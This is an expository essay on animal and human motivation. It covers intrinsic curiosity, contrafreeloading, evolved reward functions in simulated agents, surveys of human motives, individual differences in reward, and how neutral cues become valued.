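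Harlow described the monkeys as intrinsically motivated, meaning that they did something for its own sake rather than for an outside reward. Other experiments support this idea. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reports that hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and that rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Butler and Harlow reported in 1954 that monkeys in dim quarters solved puzzles to open a door and look into the next room. According to Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook page on this work, a toy train attracted them more than a bowl of fruit. They could only look at the fruit, so this doesn't tell us whether they would have given up a meal to see the train. Even insects seem to play. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, cites experiments in which bumblebees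 rolled small balls around without getting anything for it.

Clark Hull, whose theory of drives dominated psychology in the 1940s, traced every motive to a bodily need. On his view, exploring becomes attractive by association because it has led to food in the past. Animals do learn this way, through a process called conditioned reinforcement, in which they come to work for a neutral cue that has repeatedly come with a reward. But Singh and colleagues give two reasons why this process can't explain exploration. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. And animals usually stop working for a learned cue when the food stops coming, whereas they keep working for the chance to explore without any further food. The second reason seems stronger, because even newborns have been fed and so have had some chance to learn the association.

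### Working for food that is free

Animals sometimes work for food when they could have the same food for free. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage*, a study of grey parrots, credits Jensen with first describing it, in rats, in the 1960s. Researchers have since found it in pigs, giraffes, starlings, Siamese fighting fish, American crows and humans.

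Contrafreeloading can mean that an animal prefers to work for food, or only that it is willing to work before the free food has run out. Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*, tested both in 38 pet dogs. At each of ten meals, a dog found half its food on a tray and the other half hidden in a mat made of fleece strips. The dogs showed no preference for approaching the mat first, but they were willing to search it while there was still food on the tray. Even this willingness is hard to explain if a dog only wants food for the least effort, because it should then empty the tray first.

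Cats are less willing than many other animals to work for food when they can get it free. In an early laboratory study, all six cats finished the free food before working for any. Rothkoff and colleagues report that in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food* (Delgado, Han and Bain, 2021), five of the 17 cats worked at least once while free food remained, but none preferred to.

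One explanation is that animals are learning where food can be found, in case the free supply ends. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* describes how Mongolian gerbils preferred hard-to-reach food when it was hidden, but took the easy food when they could see both supplies. So they apparently wanted information, not the effort itself. Another explanation is that animals like having control over their surroundings. Some rats prefer pressing a lever for food to receiving it at the same rate regardless of what they do, although pressing gives them no information about hidden supplies. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* points out that the two explanations are compatible.

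Some contrafreeloading may be habit, since animals with more training on a task do more of it. Boredom probably matters too. Animals reared with little to see or hear contrafreeload more, and according to the goat study, nobody had reported the behaviour in wild animals. But a bored animal that looks for something to do wants something other than food. Hunger reduces contrafreeloading, as one would expect if searching is modestly rewarding in itself but a serious need for food outweighs that reward.

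The first explanation is compatible with the view that animals work only for food. A gerbil that investigates a hidden food supply may want the information only as a means to future meals. To rule this out, an experimenter has to offer information that the animal can't use.

### Information that makes no difference

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, offered this kind of information to two thirsty macaques. On each trial the monkey looked at one of two coloured targets, and a few seconds later it got either a large or a small drink of water. The two sizes were equally likely whichever colour it chose. One colour brought up a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other brought up a symbol that gave no clue to the size. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative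 colour about 80% of the time, and the other monkey chose it almost always.

Knowing the size of the drink might have let the monkeys prepare their mouths and enjoy it more. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second version in which an informative symbol always appeared before the water, so the monkeys chose only whether to learn the size immediately or slightly later. They still preferred to know immediately. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices.

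The researchers also recorded from 47 presumed dopamine neurons. Cells that fired more when a large drink was coming also fired more when information was coming. The monkey with the stronger preference for information also showed the stronger neural response to the informative target. So the system that carries learning signals about water seems to respond to information about water in much the same way.

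It is less certain that information is a reward in its own right. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that conditioned reinforcement could produce the same choices if good news pleases a monkey more than bad news disappoints it. Suppose the drinks are 3 units and 1 unit of water, and a symbol's appeal is the square of the amount it predicts. The informative symbols then have an appeal of 9 or 1, which averages 5, while the meaningless symbol predicts 2 units on average and has an appeal of 4. This monkey would choose the informative colour without caring about information. *Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in ‘Observing Behavior’* (Beierholm and Dayan, 2010) proposes instead that the preference comes from a small bias in how working memory operates, possibly an automatic reaction to cues.

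If either of these accounts is right, the monkeys' preference still depends on water, an ordinary bodily reward. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for inborn curiosity than Harlow's puzzles, because the monkeys who solved those weren't learning about anything to eat or drink.

### Crows, tools and effort

*New Caledonian Crows Behave Optimistically after Using Tools* (McCoy, Schiestl and colleagues, 2019) reports signs that these crows enjoy using tools. The researchers caught fifteen wild crows and taught them that a box at one end of a table held three cubes of meat, while the same box at the other end held a quarter of a cube. The crows reached the good box in about 4 seconds on average and took about 25 seconds to reach the poor one, if they went at all. The researchers then put the box in the middle. Animals in a good mood tend to treat an ambiguous sign like this as promising,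 so a quick approach suggests a better mood.

Just before this test, each crow got a piece of meat out of an apparatus, either with a stick or with its beak. The meat was the same size either way, but the crows approached the middle box faster after using the stick. The data were about 29 times as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none.

Using a stick takes more work, but pleasure in working for food in general can't explain why the crows approached the middle box faster after using one. The experimenters also compared crows that had flown to four places to collect four small pieces of meat with crows that had found all four on the table, and the crows were slower to approach the box after the extra flying.

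McCoy and colleagues admit that a better test would have used several ambiguous positions instead of one. They also infer how much the crows liked using a tool from how quickly the birds approached something else, which measures wanting. The crows were wild and may have been getting food with tools for years, so their pleasure in tools could be an acquired incentive. The experiment is good evidence that crows get more than food out of using tools, but it can't show that the extra reward is inborn.

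Effort had a different effect in *The cost of obtaining rewards enhances the reward prediction error signal* (Tanaka, O'Doherty and Sakagami, 2019), which reports that monkeys' dopamine neurons responded more strongly to a reward after a demanding action than after an easy one. The monkeys also learned faster when the action was demanding. A reward may just have more impact on an animal that has had to work for it, so these results don't show that the monkeys wanted the demanding action.

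Anselme's 2025 theory, presented in *Unconscious will as a neurobehavioral mechanism against adversity*, starts from the observation that animals often work harder for uncertain rewards, although they prefer reliable ones. In one experiment he cites, rats searched for food among sixteen cups of sand. One landmark indicated a cup that always contained food, and another indicated a cup that contained it only 20% of the time. The rats' searches varied more when they saw the less reliable landmark. If an animal's effort simply matched its expectations, uncertainty should have made it do less.

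Anselme proposes that a manageable challenge moderately activates the hormonal system that also produces stress. This releases dopamine, which makes the effort itself "wanted" for a while. He calls this "incentive effort" and thinks it may be the unconscious basis of will. The theory could explain why people enjoy difficult games but not hopeless ones. However, it needs an independent way to tell which challenges are manageable, because otherwise we could call a challenge manageable whenever an animal persisted with it. The rats were also still looking for food, so their persistence doesn't show that effort can be attractive when there is nothing to gain.

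### When payment reduces interest

People do many things without payment, but it is hard to know whether they are after praise or some later benefit. One way to investigate is to add an obvious reward, take it away, and see how their behavior changes.

In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci had 24 students build shapes from the pieces of a Soma cube, a wooden puzzle, in three sessions. In the second session he paid half of them a dollar for each shape they completed. In every session he left the room for eight minutes, and an observer timed how long the students kept working on the puzzle when they could have read magazines instead. From the first session to the third, the average time fell from about 248 to 198 seconds among the paid students and rose from about 214 to 242 among the others. The experiment was small, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant by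 the usual standard.

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett found a larger effect in 1973. They chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw in return for a "Good Player" certificate with a ribbon, some got the same certificate as a surprise, and some got nothing. A week or two later, the pens were put out during free play with no certificate on offer. The children who had drawn for the certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with about 18% for those who had got it as a surprise and 17% for those who had got nothing. The certificate therefore reduced drawing only when it had been promised beforehand.

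Lepper and his colleagues thought the children had come to see drawing as something they did to get a certificate. A behaviourist might reply that animals often slacken for a while when a reward stops, but that reaction is usually short, so it is a less natural explanation for what children do a week or more later.

Psychologists have argued for decades about how general this "undermining effect" is. In 1994 Cameron and Pierce combined 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation overall. They found a decline only when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan objected that Cameron and Pierce had included boring tasks, where there was no interest to undermine. In their own analysis of 128 experiments, published in 1999, tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on a task by about a third of a standard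 deviation. The average person who received such a reward would be at about the 37th percentile of those who didn't. Praise increased that time by about the same amount, and unexpected rewards made no difference.

Cameron, Banko and Pierce replied in 2001 with a larger analysis that separated dull tasks from interesting ones. They found that rewards increased people's interest in dull tasks. As before, they also found that people became less interested in interesting tasks when they expected a tangible reward that depended little on how well they did. So both sides accept that promising someone a prize just for doing what they enjoy can make them less keen to do it afterwards. They still disagree about rewards for doing something well, and about how much the effect matters in schools and workplaces.

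The effect is a problem for the view that children draw only to get something else, but less so for the view that people have a fixed reward function. If people are born liking to act on their own initiative, agreeing to draw for a certificate removes some of what made drawing rewarding. The value of drawing then falls without any change in what people are born liking.

### Why evolution would reward curiosity

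Animals are born with a taste for puzzles, which may seem odd because evolution favours whatever leaves the most offspring. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explain this by separating an animal's reward function from its fitness, which in nature means roughly its success in reproducing. The animal learns from reward during its life, and natural selection favours animals whose resulting behaviour gives them higher fitness.

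Their account works as follows. Take an agent with a particular way of learning and a range of environments in which it might be born. Give it a candidate reward function r, put it in one of these environments, and let it live out its life. Call the complete history of that life h, and let F(h) be its fitness. Repeat this in many environments to find the average. Then do the same with every other candidate, and keep the one with the highest average:

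r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

E is the expected, or average, value. r* doesn't have to be defined in terms of fitness. One of the candidates rewards exactly the events that increase fitness, so r* can't do worse than that one. It can do better if the agent doesn't live long enough, or see enough, to learn what leads to fitness.

Singh and his colleagues tested this in a simulated world with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, the best gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, so thirst was bad in itself. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. A penalty of about 0.04 worked best, and some functions made relieving thirst so rewarding that the agent neglected to eat. An agent that lived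 long enough could have learned the value of water from its connection with food, but an agent born disliking thirst didn't have to spend time learning it.

In a later experiment, Singh and colleagues gave the agent no food for the first half of its life, then put food in closed boxes for the second half. The best reward function still penalized hunger less next to a half-open box (−0.01) than elsewhere (−0.05). The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and by the time food appeared, it had learned where the boxes were and how to open them. An observer who saw only the first half would say that the agent was playing.

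Curiosity made an even bigger difference to a simulated bird that looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, a new one appeared out of sight at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned as if it needed to know only its present surroundings, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. When only eating was rewarding, it usually got stuck and ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something that the bird hadn't done recently in that place. With this function, it ate about 409.

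Singh and colleagues measured novelty as 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action it took one step ago scores 0, and one it took ten steps ago scores 0.9. A bird that stays in one corridor soon gets low scores, so it goes to look in the others.

In these simulations, the experimenters chose which features a reward function could include, so novelty could be selected only because they had included it. The results show that selection for fitness can favour an inborn reward for exploring or playing, but not that this happened in monkeys or people. Evidence for that has to come from studies of animals and infants. Together, the simulations and those studies make it reasonable to think that curiosity can be as inborn as hunger.

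An inborn reward can also be so general that a fixed rule could lead to very different pursuits without specifying any of them. Belikov discusses "empowerment", which measures how much an agent's choice of action can affect what happens next. In the middle of a small grid, an agent that can move in four directions can reach four different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall and leave it where it is, so only three outcomes are possible and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. An agent that finds empowerment rewarding will prefer the middle. The same rule would apply to a box of tools or a piano, which also offer many possible outcomes. This doesn't guarantee an interesting life, because the agent may settle in a small area with plenty of options and never leave.

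### Contraception

Couples who use contraception seek sex while preventing the reproduction that evolution favoured it for. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* uses this to show that evolution didn't give people the goal of spreading their genes. We can enjoy sex whether or not it is likely to produce a child. If men wanted above all to have as many descendants as possible, they would be eager to donate to sperm banks.

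A creature could in principle want only descendants. It would eat because it knew that starving creatures don't reproduce, and explore its surroundings because it knew that exploring often turns up something useful. But it would need to know a great deal about causes and effects, and people have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries. An animal needs to know now whether to eat an apple. Yudkowsky argues that evolution therefore rewarded immediate things, such as sweetness, that used to go with reproductive success. When people became intelligent, they used their intelligence to get more of what they already liked. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who say that wanting only descendants would work better for an agent that fully understood the world, but that one without this understanding does better if it also values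 things like eating and sex.

Couples who use contraception still want sex, so contraception doesn't refute the claim that people work only for food and sex. But it does show that sex itself only tends to lead to offspring. Singh and colleagues conclude that sex and childhood play differ only in degree, because play also contributes to reproduction, though less directly.

People and other animals therefore work for things besides food and sex. This is compatible with a fixed inborn reward function, because a monkey born with a taste for puzzles doesn't change its reward function by solving one. The list of innate incentives just has to be longer, with evidence for each one. To show that a love of chess is inborn, for example, we would need the kind of evidence we have for exploration, which appears before anyone has had much chance to learn it and lasts even when it leads to no other reward.

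## Which rewards do all people share, and where do people differ?

Nearly everyone wants food, water and sex at the right moment and wants to avoid pain. Once curiosity and play count as inborn rewards too, the list needs some limit, because anyone can invent a motive for every activity they observe. Psychologists have drawn up several lists of motives they think all people share, including one with three entries and another with fifteen.

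### Lists of human motives

The psychologist Abraham Maslow published the best-known list of human motives in 1943. In Rigoli's summary, the full version runs from bodily needs through safety, love and belonging, self-esteem, intellectual stimulation, and beauty and order to self-actualization, which means realising one's talents. Maslow thought people pursue a motive only after satisfying the ones before it. He relied mostly on clinical experience and earlier theories, and he later based his picture of self-actualization on people he admired, such as Lincoln and Einstein.

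The order of needs is the easiest part of Maslow's theory to test. In 2011 Tay and Diener analysed survey answers from about 60,000 people in 123 countries. People who had met more of their needs were generally happier, but people with good relationships and respect tended to be happier even when they were short of food or safety. This is evidence against a strict order, though not against Maslow's list of needs. He also allowed for exceptions, including martyrs, which would cover the hunger strikers of 1981, but his theory rules out less with each exception he allowed.

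Edward Deci, who ran the puzzle experiment with paid students, and his colleague Richard Ryan list only three psychological needs. Competence is feeling able to do things, relatedness is feeling close to other people, and autonomy is acting willingly instead of under pressure. Someone can be autonomous without being independent, for example by willingly following her parents' advice. Deci and Ryan proposed these needs to explain the results of experiments on why people gain or lose interest in a task. To refute this list, someone would have to find people who are no better off when one of the needs is met.

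Deci and Ryan's claim about needs concerns what is good for people, whereas a reward function describes what people seek. Someone short of vitamin B12, for example, needs it but usually doesn't crave it. The two could overlap a great deal, but evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

In 2010 Douglas Kenrick and his colleagues rebuilt Maslow's pyramid with ideas from evolutionary biology. Their pyramid starts with bodily needs, followed by self-protection, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and, at the top, parenting, which replaces self-actualization. They thought that artists and scientists who develop their talents are largely pursuing status and, through status, mates. The motives develop in roughly this order over a lifetime, and earlier ones stay active when later ones appear. It would count against the theory if a motive failed to develop in some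 society, or if the relevant situation failed to arouse it. Some of the evidence that situations arouse these motives came from the studies of romantic photographs and stories that Shanks and colleagues could not reproduce.

Aunger and Curtis (2013), in *The Anatomy of Motivation*, try to deduce the list instead. They ask which tasks our ancestors had to manage to survive and reproduce in the human way of life, and assume that evolution produced a motive for each. Their fifteen motives are hunger, comfort, fear, disgust, lust, attracting a mate, love, nurture, hoarding, creating, curiosity, play, affiliation, status and justice. They describe the list as "necessary and sufficient", so a single missing or superfluous motive would refute it. But it is hard to agree on whether a motive is missing. A love of music, for example, could be a sixteenth motive, a kind of play, or a way to attract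 a mate.

A later study, whose abstract Neuroscience News reproduces, analysed 510 British residents' answers to 150 questions and found that all fifteen motives could be told apart. This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers had settled on the fifteen beforehand. If they chose questions to match, the answers would tend to fall into fifteen groups even if different questions would have produced twelve or twenty. The study also covered only one country.

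These lists differ mainly in how finely they divide motives. All four include a wish for other people's company, and some evidence for that wish doesn't depend on anyone's theory. According to Rigoli, very young children in every culture studied seek closeness with adults, try to share their attention and spontaneously help. He concludes that people have at least two kinds of innate motive besides bodily ones, social and cognitive, with the cognitive kind including the curiosity that appears soon after birth. This conclusion is modest, but it has better evidence than any complete list of motives.

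### Asking people in many countries

*Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) tested Deci and Ryan's claim on 1,051 students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. The students rated statements about how far their lives met the three needs and answered questions about their well-being. The study used half of the sample to develop the questionnaire and the other half to test the theory.

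In the test half, students who felt more competent, closer to others and more autonomous also felt more alive and energetic. A student one standard deviation higher in competence than another, but equal in the other two needs, scored about 0.42 standard deviations higher on vitality. The figures for relatedness and autonomy were 0.22 and 0.19. For satisfaction with life, autonomy was the strongest predictor (0.42) and competence had no detectable association of its own. These relationships did not differ significantly between the countries, as the theory predicts.

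But this half had fewer than 150 students per country, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. The researchers had also removed four statements that students in different countries seemed to understand differently. Chinese students, for example, may have taken "I feel free to do things my own way" to be about independence. The comparison would be unfair if such statements were kept, but removing them also makes the cultures look more alike. In an earlier study by the same team, with 324 Chinese and 359 Belgian students, relatedness made no separate contribution to well-being, and the Chinese students' answers about autonomy were not very consistent with one another.

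Chen and colleagues also asked how much the students wanted more of each need. Those who felt their autonomy was frustrated tended to want more of it (a correlation of 0.41). Students who didn't particularly want more of a need seemed to benefit from having it met as much as those who did. This supports the comparison with vitamins, but it also means the study can't show whether everyone finds autonomy rewarding. The study also doesn't show that meeting the needs makes people happy, since cheerful students may answer every question more positively.

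For *Family Matters*, Ko, Pick and colleagues asked 7,296 people in 27 countries, from the United States to Uganda, what they pursue, using a questionnaire based on motives like those in Kenrick's pyramid. In every country, people rated caring for their family and keeping their partner above finding a new one. The gap between caring for family and seeking a mate was about one and a half standard deviations, and even single people put family well ahead. Men rated seeking a mate higher than women did, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. (The paper has a 2021 corrigendum, which anyone who needs the exact effect sizes should check.) *Family still matters* (2022), a follow-up with nearly 16,000 people in 42 countries, found the same order during the COVID-19 pandemic.

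The low ranking of finding a mate would be odd if people worked only for food and sex. However, the average participant in the 27 countries was 24 years old, and wanting a partner is not the same as wanting sex. People might also say that family comes first because it sounds good.

Ko and colleagues address this last worry in another study, in which 565 people described what they would be doing if they were pursuing meaning, fulfilment of their potential, or pleasure, and then rated how much each motive was involved. Seeking a mate ranked below family when the question was about meaning, but about equal to it when the question was about pleasure. Status ranked highest for fulfilling one's potential. Ko and colleagues infer that people don't simply approve of family motives and disapprove of sexual ones. But the results also show how much a ranking depends on the wording of the question.

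A questionnaire can show that people in Uganda and Belgium recognise the same motives in themselves and rank them similarly, but not what they would give up to satisfy those motives or whether the motives are inborn. The thirsty volunteers poured themselves more to drink after a smiling face had flashed past too quickly to notice, so they could not have reported what made the drink attractive. A father may sincerely rate his children above everything and still spend most of his evenings at the office, perhaps to earn money for them or perhaps because he likes it there. To find out which, one would have to watch what he does when his family no longer needs the money.

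### The same tastes in everyone

One response to the father and others like him is that people differ only in their circumstances. The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) defend a strong version of this idea in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Latin for "there is no arguing about tastes." They mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are stable and the same for everyone, whereas people usually take the saying to mean that tastes are too personal to discuss. When two people behave differently, Stigler and Becker say economists should look for a difference in prices, income or accumulated experience.

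Their theory distinguishes the goods people buy from the "commodities" people ultimately care about. A concert ticket is a good. Music appreciation is a commodity, which a listener produces from her time and her skill as a listener. In the terms of means and ends, commodities are the ends, and tickets are only means. For music, the theory is

U = U(M, Z) and M = M(t, S)

where U is the person's overall satisfaction, M is music appreciation, Z is everything else she cares about, t is the time she spends listening and S is her "music capital", the skill she has built up through earlier listening and education. The function U never changes. But S grows as she listens, and a higher S means that she gets more out of every hour.

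Suppose that M = t × S and that an hour of her time is worth $20. As a beginner she has S = 1, so an hour produces one unit of appreciation, which costs her $20. Years later she has S = 4, so an hour produces four units and each costs $5. She now enjoys more music because each unit costs her less, while her tastes have stayed the same.

Listening today also builds skill that will save time later, so the full price of a unit is

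price = w/MP − A

Here w is the value of an hour, MP is the number of extra units an extra hour produces, and A is the value of the time she will save in future. If A is $6 for the beginner and $1 for the experienced listener, who has fewer years left to benefit, the price falls from $20 − $6 = $14 to $5 − $1 = $4.

She doesn't necessarily spend more time on music as a result. If she consumes 12 units a week instead of 2 because each takes less time, her listening time rises from 2 hours to 12/4 = 3. If she only wants 6 units, it falls to 6/4 = 1.5 hours, even though she gets three times as much out of music as before. Stigler and Becker therefore predict that listening becomes a growing habit when people consume much more as each unit takes less time.

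They reverse the argument for heroin. The commodity is euphoria, and each use reduces the user's capacity to produce it later. Suppose two doses once gave him four units of euphoria each, eight in total, and a dose now gives him only one. If he won't settle for less than five units, he has to take five doses. He uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his tastes haven't changed. A tax on heroin should therefore have a small effect on how much addicts use, while a tax on a "beneficial" addiction like music should have a larger effect.

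These are real predictions, but they come from assumptions about particular commodities. The general thesis, that everyone has the same unchanging tastes, rules out very little. If a man listens to Mahler every day for ten years and still dislikes it, we can say he is bad at building music capital. If last year's fashionable coat now looks ridiculous to its owner, Stigler and Becker say she wanted social distinction all along and the coat no longer provides it. They concede this sounds "somewhat circular". Since nobody can observe music capital or euphoria directly, economists can always adjust them until tastes come out constant. An economist who allows tastes to change can usually fit the same behaviour just as well.

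Stigler and Becker know they can't prove their thesis directly. They defend it as a research policy, because an economist who explains a puzzle by a change in tastes has stopped looking for a better explanation. That is sensible advice for economists, but it doesn't show that people have the same tastes.

Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, clarifies what the thesis denies by comparing three models. In one, people change their preferences only because they get new information. In another, their underlying beliefs can change too, but their fundamental desires stay fixed. The most general model allows those desires to change as well. The psychologist Martin Seligman got stomach flu after eating a steak with sauce béarnaise, and afterwards he couldn't stand the sauce, although he knew it hadn't made him ill. No new belief about the sauce explains this,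 so it looks like a change in what he liked. A follower of Stigler and Becker could still answer that his underlying tastes were the same, and that he had lost the capital, built up through past experience, that let him enjoy the sauce.

### People who lack a common reward

Some people don't respond at all to things that seem to reward or punish almost everyone else. In 2006 Cox and colleagues described six members of three families from northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. They could feel touch, warmth and cold. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them, and most had broken bones without noticing. The research began with a boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before he turned fourteen, after jumping off a roof.

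People born unable to feel pain have to be taught to avoid injury. So evolution seems to have made pain bad in itself, rather than injury, much as it made sex attractive rather than reproduction. Some of them have mutations in SCN9A, a gene that pain-sensing nerve cells need to send their signals. The rule that pain is bad may be intact in these people, with no pain for it to act on. There is a little evidence for this. In 2015 Minett and colleagues gave one woman with the condition naloxone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, and she then felt pain from heat that had not hurt her before.

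Sex as a reward seems to cover several things, including attraction, physical pleasure and love, and a person can have some without the others. In 2004 the psychologist Anthony Bogaert reported that about 1% of more than 18,000 people in a British survey said they had never felt sexually attracted to anyone. Researchers don't know the cause, and they disagree about how many of these people would call themselves asexual. Some asexual people masturbate, and many fall in love. In a small study in 2011, Brotto and Yule showed erotic films to 38 women and found that the seven asexual women had a genital response similar to that of the others. This doesn't show that the asexual women wanted sex, because genital responses are a poor guide to what women are attracted to.

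Music is the clearest case of a reward that people differ on. Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2014) chose thirty students who enjoyed music a lot, an average amount or hardly at all, ten of each. The students listened to music and rated their pleasure, and also did a task in which they had to respond quickly to win money or avoid losing it. Those who hardly enjoyed music reported little pleasure from it, and their heart rate and skin showed no sign of hidden excitement. They could tell what emotion a piece was meant to express, so the cause wasn't a failure to hear it properly. They responded to money as much as the other students did.

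Martínez-Molina and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2016 while scanning the brains of 45 people. In those who didn't enjoy music, a region deep in the brain that responds to many kinds of reward reacted less than usual to music but normally to winning money. Its activity was also less closely coordinated with that of the part of the cortex that processes sound. These people's hearing and reward system both seem to work, but with a weak connection between them.

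### Different settings or different functions?

Suppose we describe everyone's inborn reward function as a sum:

reward = a × food + b × company + c × music + …

We could say that all people share one reward function with the same terms but different weights a, b and c. Somebody who doesn't care for music then has a c, the weight on music, of zero. We could also say that this person has a different function, with no term for music. Both descriptions give the same number for every outcome, so we couldn't tell from the person's choices which one is correct.

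The claim that people share a reward function has the same weakness as Stigler and Becker's theory. If we can add any number of terms, we can describe any two creatures as having the same function. For example, a crow and a human would share a function that includes a term for carrion, with a large weight for the crow. The claim is informative only if the list of terms is short and we fix it before looking at the people it is supposed to describe.

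Genetics can then help show how many settings there are. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. These studies estimate heritability, the proportion of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences. The simplest estimate is twice the difference between the trait's correlation in identical twins and its correlation in fraternal twins. If appetite correlates at 0.8 in identical twins and 0.5 in fraternal twins, heritability is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6, or 60%.

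Llewellyn and colleagues (2010) asked the parents of about 2,400 pairs of British twins how the babies had fed in their first three months, when they drank only milk. The estimated heritability was 53% for how much a baby enjoyed feeding and 72% for how easily it got full. Parents who know that their twins are identical may exaggerate how alike they are, which would raise these estimates. Still, babies this young have had little time to learn eating habits, so people probably start life with differences in how much they enjoy food and how easily they get full.

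Heritability measures how much of the difference between people is due to genes, so neither a high nor a low heritability shows whether a reward is inborn. If every baby enjoyed milk equally, there would be no differences for genes to explain, even if the enjoyment were innate.

People must have several sensitivities to reward, at least one of them fairly specific to music. If they had only a general one, somebody who got little from music would also get little from money and food, and the students in Mas-Herrero's experiment are evidence against this. Bignardi and colleagues found further evidence against it in a 2025 study of about 9,000 Swedish twins. They attributed up to 54% of the differences in how rewarding people find music to genes, and about 70% of that genetic influence was independent of both general sensitivity to reward and the ability to perceive music.

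It also matters whether people who lack a reward are at the end of a continuous range. Enjoyment of music varies gradually, and the students who hardly enjoyed it just had the lowest scores, which fits a shared function with a low setting. The complete absence of pain in the Pakistani families is a sharp break caused by a single gene, but the naloxone result suggests that the missing part is the signal rather than the response to it. If a drug restored the signal and a patient felt the heat clearly but didn't mind it at all, the case that her reward function was different would be much stronger. Some people with brain damage report something like this, called pain asymbolia, although they usually minded pain before the damage.

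People don't all share one reward function if that means the same weights, because babies already differ in how much they enjoy milk. They may still share a short list of inborn rewards, with the weights on some of them at or near zero for some people. These differences matter when trying to motivate people, since a promise of sex won't motivate a man who has never wanted it.

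## How do neutral things become wanted for their own sake?

Nobody is born wanting banknotes or a win for the local football team, but many adults go to great trouble for them. A list of inborn rewards doesn't explain how such things come to matter. The oldest explanation from the laboratory is conditioned reinforcement, which Hull's theory also used to explain exploration. In a typical experiment, a light comes on just before a hungry rat gets food. Later the rat will press a lever repeatedly to turn on the light, even though the lever never brings food.

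This doesn't yet show that the rat wants the light for its own sake. It may press because it expects food to follow, as food always has. The light would then be like the coins for the vending machine, and the rat would have the same ends as before.

### Spoiling the food

To find out, an experimenter can make the food unappealing and see whether the rat still works for the light. Psychologists call this a devaluation test. *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation* (Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) reports one that used sugar water. As Rigoli describes it, the rats first learned that a visual cue came before the sugar. The researchers then gave them sugar with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick, so that the sugar became repellent. The rats got a lever that produced the cue only after this, and they pressed it repeatedly. Habit can't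 explain this, because they had never pressed the lever while they still liked sugar.

*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) reported a similar result. Rats learned that one cue came before flavoured sugar pellets, and were also shown a control cue they had no reason to value. Half the rats then learned to refuse the pellets, which had made them sick. The researchers took away the food cup and gave every rat a lever and a chain, one of which produced the pellet cue for a second and the other the control cue. The rats worked more for the pellet cue, with no detectable difference between those the pellets had made sick and the rest. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a moderate loss of interest in the cue.

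The same researchers created a cue that told a rat which food was coming but had little value of its own. Suppose a rat already knows that a certain light means a grape pellet. The experimenter adds a sound to the light and delivers a banana pellet, which rats like just as much. The meal is as good as the rat expected, so the sound gains no general value, but the rat can still learn that the sound goes with banana. The five rats in this experiment worked as hard for such a sound as for an ordinary cue.

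A cue can therefore attract an animal because it has value of its own or because it brings a particular food to mind. Burke and colleagues suggest that people respond to cues in both ways too. Money and company logos seem to have value of their own, whereas you may like a song because it was playing when you met someone special.

Animals with the same training can differ in what they become attached to. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, some of the 48 rats tended to approach a cue for sugar, while others went to the place where the sugar would arrive. After the rats had been made sick by the sugar, they lost interest in the place but not in the cue.

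The cue itself can also be spoiled. Elliott, in *Outcome Devaluation Of A Conditioned Reinforcer*, paired a cue with food and later with a painful shock. Rats that then met the cue again pressed a lever less than rats that hadn't. They apparently had to experience the cue again to learn that it had become unpleasant. In this respect, the rats treated a learned reward much as they treat food, since Balleine's full rats also kept pressing for food until they had tasted it while full.

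### A cue for a cue

A cue that has gained value can pass some of it on to another cue. Rigoli describes a 1980 study in which the psychologist Robert Rescorla taught animals that a visual cue came before food. He then taught them that a tone came before the visual cue, but food never followed the tone. When the food later lost its value, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* credits an earlier finding of the same kind to Holland and Rescorla.

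Rigoli concludes that the tone had become purely an end, while the visual cue was partly a means to food. If the same is true of people, spoiling a bodily reward may do little to weaken an end several steps away from it.

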